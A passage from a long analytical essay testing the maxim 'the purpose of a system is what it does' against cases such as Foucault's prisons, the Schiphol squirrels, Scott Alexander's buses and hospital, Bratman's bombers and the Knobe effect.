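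Ferguson claimed only that the project had been instrumental in the founding of the district and the arrival of the soldiers, and accepted that it had not caused either. The army might have come without the road, perhaps later and in smaller numbers. He also warned that Lesotho was an extreme case, because its economy depended on a neighbour's mines and fitted the planners' assumptions unusually badly.

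### A century and a half of prison reform

Ferguson borrowed the question of what a failure is good for from Michel Foucault's *Discipline and Punish* (1975), a history of punishment centred on France. Foucault did not rely on Beer either. His book came out four years before *The Heart of Enterprise*, and he worked from French prison debates, newspapers and penal theory.

Foucault noticed that the standard complaints about prison are almost as old as prison itself. Between 1820 and 1845, critics in France were already protesting that it did not reduce crime, that it introduced first offenders to experienced ones and that it forced prisoners' families to beg. In 1831 a speaker in parliament reported that 38 per cent of people released from the central prisons were convicted again.

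One case in the newspapers of the time shows how this could happen without anybody wanting it. A gilder, convicted of theft, came out of prison under police supervision and had to live in Rouen. The gilders there wanted honest workmen and would not hire an ex-convict, and the police wanted to keep track of him and would not let him look for work elsewhere. The town hall gave him eight days' work in the cemeteries at fourteen sous a day. He ate more than two pounds of bread a day at five sous a pound, which left him less than four sous for lodging and clothes. He stole again and was sent back to court.

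Foucault wrote that the prison had "always been offered as its own remedy". He argued that reformers answered the complaints by returning to the principles it was already based on. In 1847 a congress in Brussels declared that the main aim of imprisonment was to reform the convict. A French commission said much the same in 1945, and when prisoners rioted while Foucault was writing, people blamed the failure to carry out the commission's proposals.

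He then asked what purpose the failure served. He answered that lawbreaking had been scattered among ordinary people and had sometimes grown into revolt, but prison made it the trade of a small, isolated group that the police could watch and use. The police recruited informers from this group, and the authorities found men there to set on strikers. Others took a share of the profits from brothels that the police supervised.

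Foucault's conclusion is bolder than Ferguson's. He proposed that the prison "does not miss its target", and that punishment may not be intended to eliminate offences at all. He put much of this as a supposition and did not name anyone who intended it. As a claim about outcomes it is incomplete, as he partly admitted, because showing that prison fails would require measuring its effect on crime as a whole. The figure of 38 per cent has no comparison, so we can't tell from it how many of the same people would have reoffended after a fine or a flogging.

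The evidence about motives is weaker still. If the police recruited informers among ex-convicts, they benefited from there being ex-convicts, but that doesn't show that anyone set out to produce them. Foucault would have needed a case in which someone acted to protect a threatened supply of useful criminals, such as a minister who kept the residence orders because abolishing them would have deprived the police of informers. He would also have needed to show that the authorities passed over a better alternative. By his own account, the only alternative anyone seriously considered was deportation, and a government that can't think of a substitute for prison will keep its prisons whether or not it likes the results.

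### The squirrels at Schiphol

Dan Davies, a former banking regulator, draws on Beer. Hachette's blurb for his book *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) describes a company or a government department as an artificial intelligence, because it can take decisions quite distinct from the intentions of the people in it. His main concept is the accountability sink, an arrangement that produces decisions with no identifiable human owner.

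Davies first meant to write about how bad managers were. He told Salon in *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025) that after about a year he realised nobody could run an industrial society with individuals personally answerable for every decision. Some sinks are desirable. In court, for example, people want the judge to follow a written rule rather than a private prejudice. Davies turned to Beer's management cybernetics for a way to tell the useful arrangements from those that only let people avoid responsibility.

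His best-known case, quoted in the post *Accountability Sinks*, is from Schiphol airport in April 1999, when a KLM flight from Beijing brought in 440 ground squirrels bound for a customer in Athens. The animals had no import papers, so the airline could not send them on, and nobody could correct the error by sending them back. The staff had an order to carry out, and they put all 440 into an industrial shredder. According to Blinkist's summary of the book, management argued in its defence that the staff had "formally" acted correctly.

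Two ideas Davies takes from Beer help explain this. One is that anything that controls a system must be at least as complex as that system. A procedure for missing documents may work well for machine parts but offer no good option for live animals that can't be sent on or sent back. The other is that managers treat the level below them as a black box and leave it alone as long as it keeps to its budget and seems to be doing its job. To a manager upstairs, a consignment had arrived without papers and the staff had dealt with it.

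By Davies's test, quoted in Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, a sink works only if it keeps the reactions of people affected by a decision from changing how the system operates. The blog's own example is a hotel company that cuts its cleaning staff. When a guest's room isn't ready, the clerk can offer a voucher but can't report the problem to the executive who made the cut. The heating controller that measured the outside air instead of the room had the same defect. It would leave people cold indefinitely, even if nobody wanted them cold.

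Beer's approach has probably been most useful to the criticism of organisations in suggesting that a broken feedback link, rather than a motive, may explain what an organisation does. An investigator can check for a broken link by asking where the hotel guests' complaints go, who reads them, and whether the number of cleaners has ever changed in response.

The shredding of the squirrels is weak evidence of a persistent pattern because it is a single event. To show that the airport had "consistent patterns of response to stimuli", a phrase of his quoted in New Books Network's *Dan Davies, "The Unaccountability Machine"*, Davies would need to know what happened to other animals that arrived without papers. If the staff regularly destroyed them, the shredding was a policy, even if nobody thought of it as one, but if they usually found them a home, it was a lapse.

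Davies's wording leaves it unclear whether people build sinks deliberately. He writes that decision-makers "have created a handy sink" for complaints (quoted in Nehrlich, 2024, *The Unaccountability Machine, by Dan Davies*), which sounds deliberate. In DeLong's (2024) summary, no one is to blame and the entire system is at fault. The reviewer in The Irish Times (2025) remarked that this may at first look like an excuse for the guilty, but concluded that the book was an indictment of how people organise and manage such systems. Whether it excuses anyone in a given case depends on facts about individuals. An executive who closed the complaints line to save money, with no idea what callers were reporting, was careless. One who closed it after reading the complaints has more to answer for, and the hotel guest can't tell which of them he is dealing with.

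### "The machine is never broken"

The technologist Anil Dash makes a much stronger claim in *Systems* (2024). He first recommends starting from the assumption that a system's results are exactly what it was designed to produce. By the end of the essay, he presents this assumption as a "horrible truth", that all the systems around us are working correctly, without having investigated whether it holds.

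Dash's example is bail in the United States. Courts hold innocent people in dreadful conditions because those people can't afford bail, and Dash says the system was designed to do this. On this view, people who protest are telling those in charge that the system works as designed, rather than reporting a fault.

He has a practical reason for putting it so strongly. People who believe an institution is basically good tend to give it more money and wait, and its leaders become defensive when anyone challenges it. Someone who accepts that the authorities already know about the jails will stop informing them and start pressuring them, which makes sense if they do know.

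But the example shows only that poor defendants stay in jail when richer ones go home. That outcome is predictable, because a rule that makes release depend on money will produce it every time. To show that anyone designed the rule for that result, Dash would need the debates in which legislators adopted it, or a record of what judges and prosecutors did when someone offered them a way of getting defendants to court without demanding cash. He says that intent never matters nearly as much as impact, and for the person in the cell that is true. Intent matters more to someone trying to get him out. Two men might be in neighbouring cells, one because he is too poor to pay and the other because a clerk lost the receipt for his family's payment. If the machine is never broken, both are there because it is working, even though a phone call would free the second man and the first needs a change in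 the law.

### Three perspectives, and a defence

Scott Alexander's complaint is about what such language does to the people who use it. In his 2025 follow-up on Astral Codex Ten, he set out three perspectives on a failing system:

- **Naive:** it is pursuing its stated purpose as well as it can, and hidden motives never come into it.
- **Paranoid:** it fails because the people at the top want it to, and without them everything would work perfectly with no trade-offs.
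- **Balanced:** systems fail for many reasons, such as a hard problem or capture by special interests, usually in combination, and one has to look closely to find out which.

Alexander thinks the maxim mostly moves people from the balanced view to the paranoid one without anyone examining the system. People who quote it think they are moving others from the naive view to the balanced one, but he thinks almost nobody has held the naive view since the 1980s. In his original post on Astral Codex Ten, he gave the example of someone who argues that because police officers sometimes beat suspects, the purpose of the police must be to intimidate the population.

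Alexander's best evidence is that people with opposite politics infer opposite purposes for the same institution. One of his readers suggested that American criminal justice keeps imprisoning too many people, especially people of colour, because some people involved want it to. A Twitter post he found claimed that the courts keep letting criminals off lightly, so their purpose is to get people raped and murdered. Each writer picked the outcome they most objected to and called it the goal. Alexander thinks the incarceration rate reflects a contest between people who care most about crime and people who care most about the rights of suspects, with a smaller contribution from interests such as private prison owners.

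His evidence about how often people misuse the maxim is weaker. When he searched Twitter to see how people were using it, by far the largest group were praising it without applying it to anything. I would expect people to apply a great insight more often than that, but this doesn't show that the maxim mostly makes people paranoid.

Alexander's discussion of house prices is an example of a closer look. A reader claimed that his government had deliberately raised prices to benefit owners while pretending to try to lower them. Alexander replied with other causes of high prices in his own country, including residents who like their quiet suburb, environmentalists who protect empty land and investors seeking somewhere to store wealth. He also tested the reader's explanation. Permission to build towers usually makes land more valuable, so owners who cared most about the value of their property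 should welcome it, but owners tend to oppose it. This argument works only if owners know that the permission would make their land more valuable. An owner who believes that flats next door will lower the price of her house may oppose them to protect that price.

He also noted that a government may contain an affordable housing bureau that makes homes slightly cheaper than they would otherwise be, while planning rules and markets push prices up much faster. A critic who says that the purpose of "the system" is to make housing expensive has to say whether the system includes the bureau.

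Some of Alexander's readers argued that an organisation's self-interest is evidence of its motive, because people whose job is to solve a problem lose the job if they solve it. Alexander asked whether a city that abolished its fire department would have fewer fires. Such an incentive is a reason to investigate, but a firefighter who has it may still put out every fire he can reach.

The reply to Alexander that deserves the most weight came from Rob, the reader who saw the maxim as an answer to Beer's clients. He argued that restating a failing system's purpose shouldn't protect it but often does, because most people find it hard to separate intent from outcome. He added that anyone who keeps a system running after learning its results has tacitly accepted those results as its real purpose.

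The histories of the prison and of Thaba-Tseka support him on the defence. For a hundred years, French reformers responded to evidence of the prison's failure by restating nearly the same aims. In Lesotho, officials almost always recorded villagers' objections to their schemes as a lack of understanding, and in 1983 the coordinator said that, given the constraints, "I think we've got a success story here." The naive view was therefore still common well into the 1980s. It has since lost ground among aid professionals, as Alexander would expect. Venugopal (2022), in *Rendering Politics Legible in Development*, reports that the criticism of development as too technical is now widely accepted, and that many agencies routinely include political analysis when they evaluate projects. He also distinguishes agencies that deliberately avoid politics to protect their standing from those whose procedures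 exclude it without anyone intending to. Ferguson's coordinator could have worked for either kind of agency.

Rob's claim that accepting a result makes it a purpose is harder to defend. In 1979 a CIDA spokesperson reportedly admitted that Thaba-Tseka was "a very large and costly mistake", but the agency kept paying for it for almost five more years. By Rob's rule, the mistake was the project's real purpose throughout. The officials may have continued because they had signed contracts, hoped the next phase would do better, or had partners in Maseru who wanted the road finished. By 1982 they mainly wanted to get out quickly and gracefully. Rob's rule gives a good reason to ask them why they continued, but someone would have to read the agency's files to learn the answer.

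## Does the maxim mistake side effects for goals?

By Rob's rule, New York runs its buses partly to emit carbon dioxide. The people in charge know about the exhaust and keep the buses running, so they have tacitly accepted the exhaust as a purpose. Scott Alexander uses the buses as an example against the maxim because almost nobody believes this. He wants to be able to say that the bus system's purpose is to carry people and that the carbon dioxide is a side effect. A side effect, in this sense, is a result that a system produces, perhaps predictably, without adjusting its behaviour to bring it about.

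In his follow-up on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander also imagined a New York government department that exists to emit as much carbon dioxide as possible. People sometimes ride motorcycles along its vast network of pipes to get around, so the department moves people and emits gas, just as the bus system does. Alexander thinks the two still differ, because the bus system is meant to transport people and the department is meant to emit gas.

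He expected someone to answer that the quantities differ, since the buses move more people and the department emits more gas. But suppose the pipes become so popular that one year the department and the bus system carry the same number of people and emit the same amount of gas. An observer who had only the annual totals couldn't tell them apart. If an engineer then offered both a cheap device that captured the gas, the bus system would have a reason to install it, and the department would refuse it.

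Alexander's example from real politics is President Biden's ban on sending Nvidia's advanced chips to China. The ban alone could reflect a wish to slow down Chinese AI, a grudge against Nvidia's chief executive, or a wish to stop Chinese people getting addicted to video games. Nobody takes the video game explanation seriously, because people also know what the government said, who lobbied it and what policymakers worry about. Anyone who identifies one result as the purpose relies, or should rely, on similar evidence.

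### Counting everything

Beer's defenders reply that Alexander has misapplied the maxim. They say the method requires looking at all of a system's outcomes, so a cybernetician studying a bus system would consider the passengers it moves as well as its exhaust.

However, a complete list of outcomes doesn't rank them. Besides passengers and carbon dioxide, the list for the buses would include wages, noise, worn roads and, as Alexander points out, crushed ants. An observer can't rank these by physical size, because journeys and tonnes of gas have no common unit. They could be ranked by monetary value, but that wouldn't identify the system's purpose. Suppose a bus trip is worth $100 to its passengers and economists put the damage from its carbon dioxide at $2. If new research raised that estimate to $200, emission would overtake transport at the top of the list, even though the bus company had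 changed nothing.

Beer might not have objected, since he left it to each observer to impute a purpose. But a climate campaigner who says in that sense that the purpose of the buses is to heat the planet has only said which result matters to her. To say something about the people who run the buses, she needs a way to tell which results they are trying to produce.

### Two bombers

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) that people settle on plans in advance, and that these plans guide and coordinate what they do later in ways that ordinary desires don't. An intention is typically part of such a plan.

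His best-known illustration comes from a later book, which The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* quotes at length. Two pilots want to weaken the enemy. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school, killing the children and terrorising the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant. He knows the bombs will also destroy the school next door and kill the children in it. He has worried about this a great deal but has concluded that destroying the plant is worth it. On the common-sense view, Terror Bomber intends the deaths as a means to victory, whereas Strategic Bomber only expects them.

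Peet, in *Contrastive Intentions*, sets out three marks by which Bratman distinguished an intended result from an expected one:

1. An intended result sets further problems of means. Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, so he needs to know when the school is full. Strategic Bomber has no such problem to solve.
2. It rules out conflicting plans. Suppose a commander proposes dropping leaflets that would persuade families to leave the town. Terror Bomber has to oppose the leaflets or give up his plan, but Strategic Bomber can welcome them.
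3. It guides action. If the children move to a church hall across the river, Terror Bomber turns towards the hall, while Strategic Bomber flies on to the plant.

In Peet's own example, a billionaire pays a man called Ben to fill a house with poisonous gas. Ben discovers a family inside and doesn't want to kill them, but carries on for the money. None of the three marks applies to the deaths. Yet Ben considered the deaths and chose to go on, so it seems too kind to say he had no intention concerning them. Peet proposes that intentions involve a comparison. Ben intends to kill the family *rather than* stop pumping, but he doesn't intend to kill them rather than let them live, because he would gladly keep pumping if they could survive it.

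This is a helpful correction to Rob's rule. The transport authority emits carbon dioxide rather than stop the buses, but that doesn't mean it rejected clean buses. So a critic who says an organisation "chose" a bad result should be able to say which alternative it turned down.

Rob is right that knowing about a result changes the position of the people who carry on. Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, imagines a father who can't both attend a job interview and collect his child from school. He decides to go to the interview but treats leaving the child there as something he merely predicts rather than decides. Rozeboom argues that a rational decision includes a willingness to bear the costs one has foreseen, even though one doesn't intend them. By the same reasoning, an authority that runs buses after considering the exhaust has also decided to put up with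 the exhaust. People can hold it responsible for that without claiming that it is trying to produce exhaust.

Means and side effects are sometimes hard to tell apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* calls this the problem of closeness: some harms are so close to the means a person uses that it is unclear whether he intends them. Bratman's marks suggest that a diesel engine's carbon dioxide is a side effect, though one might argue that it is part of the means, since the engine works by burning fuel and burning diesel produces the gas. The operator's problem is how to get power, and an engine that gave the same power without the gas would solve it just as well.

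### What an outsider could see

Unlike a pilot, who can keep his plan in his head, an organisation has to share its plans among its staff, and it usually writes some of them down. This makes it fairly easy to look for problems of means. A bus authority has people who draw up timetables, budgets for new routes and surveys of where passengers want to go. If it also has an office concerned with carbon dioxide, that office will be looking for ways to emit less. If an investigator found a committee on how to emit more per mile, that would be good evidence that emitting carbon dioxide was one of the authority's goals.

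The absence of such a committee is weaker evidence. People with a disreputable aim may avoid writing it down, and some aims require no planning because the result comes about by itself. A politician who wanted poor defendants to stay in jail wouldn't need a plan if the existing bail rules already kept them there. He would only have to leave the rules alone, and a colleague who had never thought about bail would do the same.

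In a case like that, an observer learns more from the proposals an organisation rejects. Leah Libresco Sargeant, a reader whose comment Alexander reprinted, suggested asking whether a system would happily switch to producing the good result without the bad one. She thought a cancer hospital would, but the process under NEPA, the American environmental review law, would not. Her question comes from the Catholic doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits a harm as a side effect that it forbids as a means.

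The answer depends on what the alternative costs. Suppose a manufacturer offers clean buses that are otherwise as good as diesel ones. The table shows the choices we would expect from two bus operators with different attitudes to carbon dioxide, and from Alexander's department if it ran buses.

| Price of a clean bus | Operator that regrets the emissions | Operator that doesn't care about them | Department that aims at them |
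|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 more than diesel | May buy it | Refuses | Refuses |
| $50,000 less than diesel | Buys it | Buys it | Refuses |

An operator that doesn't care will also refuse to pay extra, so that refusal doesn't prove a hidden aim, though critics often treat it as proof. Only a refusal of the cheaper clean bus distinguishes the department from an indifferent operator. Even then, an investigator would have to check for some other reason, such as a depot with no chargers. Di Nucci, in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, similarly argues that the thought experiment about the bombers leaves too much open about their circumstances and psychology, so a difference there might account for the moral difference between them.

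An outsider can use the perturbation test to check whether a goal guides a system's actions. In Lesotho, for example, central control passes that test and also meets the criterion about conflicting plans, because the government blocked the plan to move authority out of the capital.

All three of Bratman's marks are about a single planner, though, and an organisation may contain several who disagree. Alexander replied to Sargeant with the example of a charity that helps the poor and pays its chief executive a high salary. The board, the donors and the junior staff would agree to stop paying him if the charity could help the poor just as much, but he wouldn't. The charity's actions are a compromise among these people. An observer could find out what each of them would accept and who usually wins, but "the purpose of the charity" may not refer to anything beyond that.

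### The heart and its sound

Biologists distinguish a function from a side effect without asking what anyone intends. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Both effects are regular and easy to observe, but biologists call pumping the heart's function and the sound a by-product.

In 1973, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of a thing X is to do Y if X is there because it does Y, and Y is a result of X's being there. By this definition, the heart's function is to pump blood, since that is why animals have hearts. Its thumping is a side effect, even though doctors have since found it useful.

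*Functional explanation*, which sets out Wright's analysis, objects that the condition "X is there because it does Y" is too weak to exclude mere effects. Suppose wet leaves get stuck over a drain and hold back water, and the weight of the water keeps them pressed against the grating. The leaves are still there because they block the drain, and the drain is blocked because the leaves are there, but it would be odd to say that blocking drains is their function.

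Ruth Millikan, another American philosopher, held that a function requires a history of selection. In the standard formulation of this selected-effects account, which Buller gives, a trait has the function of producing an effect if, at some point in evolutionary history, the trait was selected over alternatives because it produced that effect. On this account, blocking drains isn't a function of the leaves, because they didn't win out over other leaves by blocking drains better and then produce more leaves like themselves.

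The Brains Blog's *Rethinking Biological Functions* contrasts this with the causal-role account, on which a function is any causal role a part plays in a complex system. The causal-role account is closer to the maxim, since an observer can apply it by studying how the thing works now. One historical case also supports it, since William Harvey announced what the heart is for in 1616, long before anyone had heard of natural selection. But the account allows a part as many functions as the part has roles, so the observer still has to decide which capacity of the larger system needs explaining.

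The selected-effects account ranks the buses' effects in a way that an investigator could check. Suppose a city tries out ten routes, keeps the six that carry the most people and closes the rest. The six still run because they carried people. They may also emit more carbon dioxide than the closed routes did, since busy routes need more buses, so the investigator should look for routes where only one of the two is high. If the city closes a route with high emissions and few passengers, and keeps one with low emissions and many passengers, it was selecting for passengers.

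The bus system as a whole is harder to judge. Most cities have only one, and it may never have competed with an alternative. The people who keep it going today may also have reasons that its founders never thought of. An account based on past selection must specify how recent the selection has to be, or it will attribute to an organisation the purposes of people who no longer run it.

### Rewards and survival

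In 2025, a former Meta and Google employee who agreed with much of Alexander's criticism proposed replacing the maxim with the idea that the purpose of a system is what it rewards people for doing. Meta says it exists to connect people, but he said it judged employees on getting users to spend more time looking at screens and clicking on ads. Google Search, he said, mainly rewarded employees for making search useful. He assumed that no police department rewards officers for shooting innocent people, so under his proposal such shootings aren't the purpose of the police, however often they happen.

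The proposal handles the buses well. The authority pays its drivers to run the service and doesn't reward anyone for producing exhaust, so emitting carbon dioxide doesn't count as a purpose. An outsider also has a fair chance of finding out what an organisation rewards, because pay scales and promotion criteria are often written down. Managers can change these rewards, which makes the proposal useful to a reformer.

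But rewards can be badly chosen. Suppose the authority pays drivers a bonus for punctuality, and they start driving past crowded stops to keep to the timetable. The proposal seems to make punctuality the purpose of the buses, even if the managers are horrified to learn about the stops. Commenters made this objection in general terms, and added that a system rewards many things, just as it does many things. A political party may pay its fundraisers for donations because it needs money to win power and change the law. The proposer answered that a party can reasonably reward fundraising as a step toward a higher goal, but only if it also rewards the higher goal or watches for ways fundraising undermines it. For the buses, that would mean checking whether anyone counts the passengers left at the stops.

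One commenter, drawing on a remark by the writer Kevin Simler, preferred to define a system's purpose as whatever it does that helps it continue to exist. This is close to Wright's analysis. The commenter applied the definition to the same buses, arguing that transporting people helps ensure there are buses next year, while emitting carbon dioxide doesn't. Providing jobs may also count as a purpose, if the workers' lobbying protects the service.

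The proposer found this fascinating but worried about how easily people can invent a story in which some bad result keeps an organisation going. For example, diesel suppliers profit from the buses and might lobby for the service, so perhaps burning diesel sustains it. To support that story, someone would have to show that the lobbying happened and affected the budget. Ferguson's suggestion about why donors kept supporting failed projects is the same kind of claim.

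What a system rewards and what keeps it funded can also suggest different purposes. Suppose Alexander's department still promotes its staff according to tonnes emitted, but the city council has lost interest in carbon dioxide and renews the budget only because so many voters ride motorcycles through the pipes. There is no need to choose between emission and transport as the department's purpose, since the promotions help predict what the engineers will do on Monday and the motorcyclists help predict whether the department will exist in five years.

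### The chairman who didn't care

Whatever criterion observers use, there is evidence that disliking a result affects their judgement. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, randomly assigned 78 people in a Manhattan park to read one of two versions of a short story. In the first, a company's vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and the environment suffers. In the second version, the word "help" replaces "harm" and the environment benefits.

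Of those who read about the harm, 82 per cent said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while 77 per cent of those who read about the benefit said he had *not* helped it intentionally. The chairman's attitude is the same in both versions. Knobe got a similar result from 42 other people with a story about a lieutenant who doesn't care whether an order gets his soldiers killed or rescues them. Across the two experiments, people rated the blame deserved for the harm at an average of 4.8 out of 6, and the praise deserved for the benefit at 1.4.

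Later researchers have repeated the chairman experiment with far more people. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists two successes. In one of them, *Many Labs 2* by Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018), the gap between answers to the two versions was 1.75 standard deviations, compared with 1.45 in the original. In *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) asked a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. They found that 90.5 per cent called the harm intentional and 7.5 per cent called the help intentional. The gap was even wider among people in managerial jobs.

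The pattern also holds for groups, which matters more for the maxim. *The Group Knobe Effect* (Michael and Szigeti, 2018) replaced the chairman with a company's board, and 96.8 per cent of readers agreed that the board had harmed the environment intentionally. In another version, every member of the board personally opposed the programme and tried to prevent it, but the company's interests prevailed and the board adopted it. In that version, 75.9 per cent still agreed that the board had harmed the environment intentionally, while 22.9 per cent agreed that it had helped intentionally when the side effect was good. Who makes the decision seems to matter, though. In *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020), the asymmetry between blame and praise appeared for people who decided on an action but not for those who carried it out.

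Philosophers disagree about whether the people in these experiments are making a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the possibility that disapproval biases how people describe an action, in which case they can't use the description as a neutral basis for blame. Proft, Dieball and Rakoczy (2019) set out the philosopher Richard Holton's kinder explanation, that someone who knowingly breaks a norm breaks it intentionally, but he conforms to a norm intentionally only if he is guided by it. The chairman knowingly broke a norm against harming the environment, but when his programme happened to help, he wasn't guided by any norm about helping.

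On either explanation, "they did it intentionally" is a poor guide to what anyone wants. In the story, the chairman doesn't care about the environment, and Peet notes that in similar cases most people who call a side effect intentional still avoid saying that the person *intended* it. The motive reading of the maxim depends on the stronger claim that somebody wants the harmful outcome. A critic may say with good reason that a company is polluting a river intentionally, meaning that it knows about the pollution and carries on, but her listeners may believe that it wants a dirty river.

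Knobe's experiment doesn't measure how often this happens. His readers knew what the chairman was thinking, whereas a critic of a real organisation has to guess. But the experiment does suggest a simple precaution, which is to ask whether the same evidence would show a purpose if the result were welcome. For example, the operators of New York's buses knowingly release large amounts of carbon dioxide every day, and carbon dioxide helps plants grow, but nobody concludes that the buses are there to help plants grow.

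## Does the maxim mistake failure and constraint for goals?

Buses produce exhaust in addition to transport. Some of Scott Alexander's other examples involve no by-product, only less of the intended result than everyone would like. A cancer hospital cures about two-thirds of its patients, and the Ukrainian army has spent years in a stalemate with Russia. Someone who applies the maxim literally has to say that these results are the purposes of the hospital and the army.

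Alexander's explanation is that cancer is hard to cure and that the Russian army also wants to win. Both are constraints, meaning limits on what a system can achieve, such as a hard problem, an opponent or a lack of means. He adds that one side loses any two-sided war that isn't a stalemate. The maxim would then imply that some armies have the purpose of winning and others have the purpose of losing, and it would be an extraordinary coincidence that every such war had matched one of each.

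One of Alexander's readers, Joost de Wit, defended the maxim even for the hospital. He argued that its money, doctors and approved medicines suit it to curing 66 per cent of patients, and that a hospital designed to cure 99 per cent would look completely different. Alexander, who has sat in on hospital administration meetings, replied on Astral Codex Ten that the only redesign he could propose there was to have more money, which the hospital had surely thought of. He argued that insurers won't pay more and that Congress weighs health care against its other priorities. He concluded that de Wit would have to redesign the whole United States around cancer care, and that his method couldn't analyse anything smaller than a country.

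Alexander's better argument is about prediction. Suppose the cure rate is on course to reach 70 per cent next year. If someone proposes a cheap and easy way to raise it further, the hospital will eventually adopt it. If someone proposes getting Dr Smith to relapse into alcoholism to bring the rate back down to 66 per cent, the hospital will fire that person. A hospital whose goal was 66 per cent would do the opposite in both cases. This is a perturbation test, though Alexander only imagined carrying it out. The hospital resembles the boiler that ran continuously on a freezing day and still heated the room only to 10 degrees.

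The army's constraint is another army, so the system boundary matters more. Taken as one system, the two armies reliably produce a stalemate, but neither would act to restore it if it broke in that army's favour. Alexander describes homelessness policy in San Francisco similarly. Some groups build shelters, while others defend homeless people's rights, which includes stopping the police from forcing anyone into a shelter. Both do what they claim, and their efforts cancel out. A critic who treats them as one system for preserving homelessness will find it harder to predict what happens when either group loses its funding.

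### An agency that keeps failing

Defenders of the maxim can respond to these examples by falling back on the sentence that follows it in Beer's book, that there is no point in giving a system a purpose it consistently fails to achieve. Alexander challenges this claim with the example of Iran's intelligence agency, which keeps failing to stop Israel from infiltrating and attacking the country's nuclear programme. He imagines two people competing to predict what the agency will do next, only one of whom is allowed to assume that its purpose is to prevent infiltration. That person will expect the agency to interview security staff and try to intercept Israeli communications, while the other has no reason to expect this rather than gardening or ballet.

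Later events loosely fit the first forecast. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Executes Two Men Convicted of Spying for Israel* (2026) reports that Tehran has stepped up executions since its war with Israel and the United States began in February, and that many of the convicts were accused of spying for Israel. But a government that mainly wanted to frighten its opponents might also hang people as spies, and a court's sentences are only indirect evidence about an intelligence agency. Better evidence would be whether the agency changes how it vets nuclear staff each time it discovers an infiltrator.

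Alexander's example refutes Beer's sentence but not the rest of the passage, where a good observer considers a system's actions as well as the state they lead to. In this example the actions and the state suggest different purposes, because the agency hunts for spies but the nuclear programme remains full of them. Beer's remark about consistent failure concerns only the state. An observer who also considers the actions can attribute to the agency a purpose it never achieves, as with Scheffler's dog pawing at the door of its cave.

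### Malfunctions

The definitional reading rules out failure, so someone who accepts it can't say that the agency is malfunctioning. A malfunction is a failure to do what a system or part is supposed to do, judged by some standard other than its present behaviour.

Biologists and philosophers have had the same argument about organs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) says that people usually want an account of function to distinguish function from malfunction. Selected-effects accounts do this by basing a heart's function on its evolutionary history, which stays the same when the heart fails. The philosopher Robert Cummins, who defends the causal-role account, rejects the requirement. In his view, if a heart has a hole in the wall between its two sides and circulates too little blood to sustain life, it simply lacks the function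 of circulating enough.

A defender of the maxim could follow Cummins and say that a failing organisation merely lacks the purpose people attribute to it. This is consistent, but it makes repairs hard to describe. One of Alexander's readers thought the maxim was a good answer to managers who blame every failure on a few bad apples. Alexander replied that sometimes the bad apples are to blame. In the 1940s and 1950s, Britain's intelligence agencies did badly against Communism partly because many of their staff, including some leaders, were Soviet spies. Results improved after the agencies replaced them.

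Most people would say that the agencies were malfunctioning and that the new staff repaired them, which the definitional reading doesn't allow. The case is awkward for Alexander too, because somebody did want the agencies to fail. The motive reading is true of the spies but not the agencies, and an investigator who dismissed all talk of hidden motives as paranoia would have missed the cause.

### When a different structure would help

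In *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does*, Aashish Reddy proposes a rule for separating the hospital from cases where the maxim works. He argues that outcomes reveal a system's purpose when the system could get different outcomes by changing its structure, especially what it rewards and penalises, but not when the problem itself sets the limit. Even an optimally designed hospital couldn't cure everyone, and there is little Ukraine's army could change that would break the stalemate. But if an army passed up reforms that would massively improve its chances, Reddy thinks it would be reasonable to wonder whether it existed to give status to certain elites.

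Reddy's example is the Civil Service, which gives its staff incentives to be slow and cautious. He thinks it would therefore be absurd to say that its purpose is to drive through rapid change. Alexander would rather say that rapid change is its purpose but perverse incentives prevent it. Reddy answers that goals are mental states and so belong to individuals, whereas purposes belong to systems. Much of this dispute is about words, since both men accept that the incentives explain the slowness. Both leave open whether anyone would act to keep the service slow.

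To find out whether Civil Service officials value slowness itself, an investigator could offer them a way to approve projects faster with no greater risk of mistakes. If they accept, they value caution and have been tolerating slowness to get it. If they refuse, they may value the slowness, perhaps because a long procedure keeps more of them employed. Reddy's evidence about incentives doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because a service that punishes mistakes will usually be slow whether or not anyone wants it to be.

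His rule also needs refining for the hospital, where part of the failure may be avoidable. Suppose that of every 100 patients, 66 recover, 30 have cancers that no existing treatment can cure, and 4 die because they wait six weeks for a scan that a better rota would provide in two. The rule excludes the 30 and draws attention to the 4, which is useful. But it doesn't follow that the hospital wants those 4 to die. The managers may not know that the rota causes deaths, or the radiologists may have refused to work at night. When nobody has made a feasible change, that is a reason to ask who knew about it. Reddy accepts something close to this, since he calls the maxim a starting point for analysis and says that people need not have designed a harmful structure consciously.

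Psychologists have studied how observers distinguish a person who can't do something from one who won't. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes an experiment in which a human repeatedly passed food to a chimpanzee through a glass panel but on some trials failed to do so. Sometimes he was unwilling and teased the ape with the food. In a matched trial he was clumsy and dropped it. The researchers made the movements of the food and the human's gaze as similar as they could. *Explaining the U-Shaped Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgments* reports that infants in similar situations responded differently to unwilling and unable adults even though the outcomes were identical, so they must have been using the way the adult failed. An observer who has only an organisation's annual results has less evidence than those infants had for telling whether it was unwilling or unable.

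### How much a lasting failure proves

An invented example shows why it matters how a system fails. A benefits office is supposed to decide claims within six weeks, but for five years it has taken six months. Someone in charge may want the delay, for instance to save money. The claims may also be hard to assess with the staff available, or nobody in charge may be paying attention.

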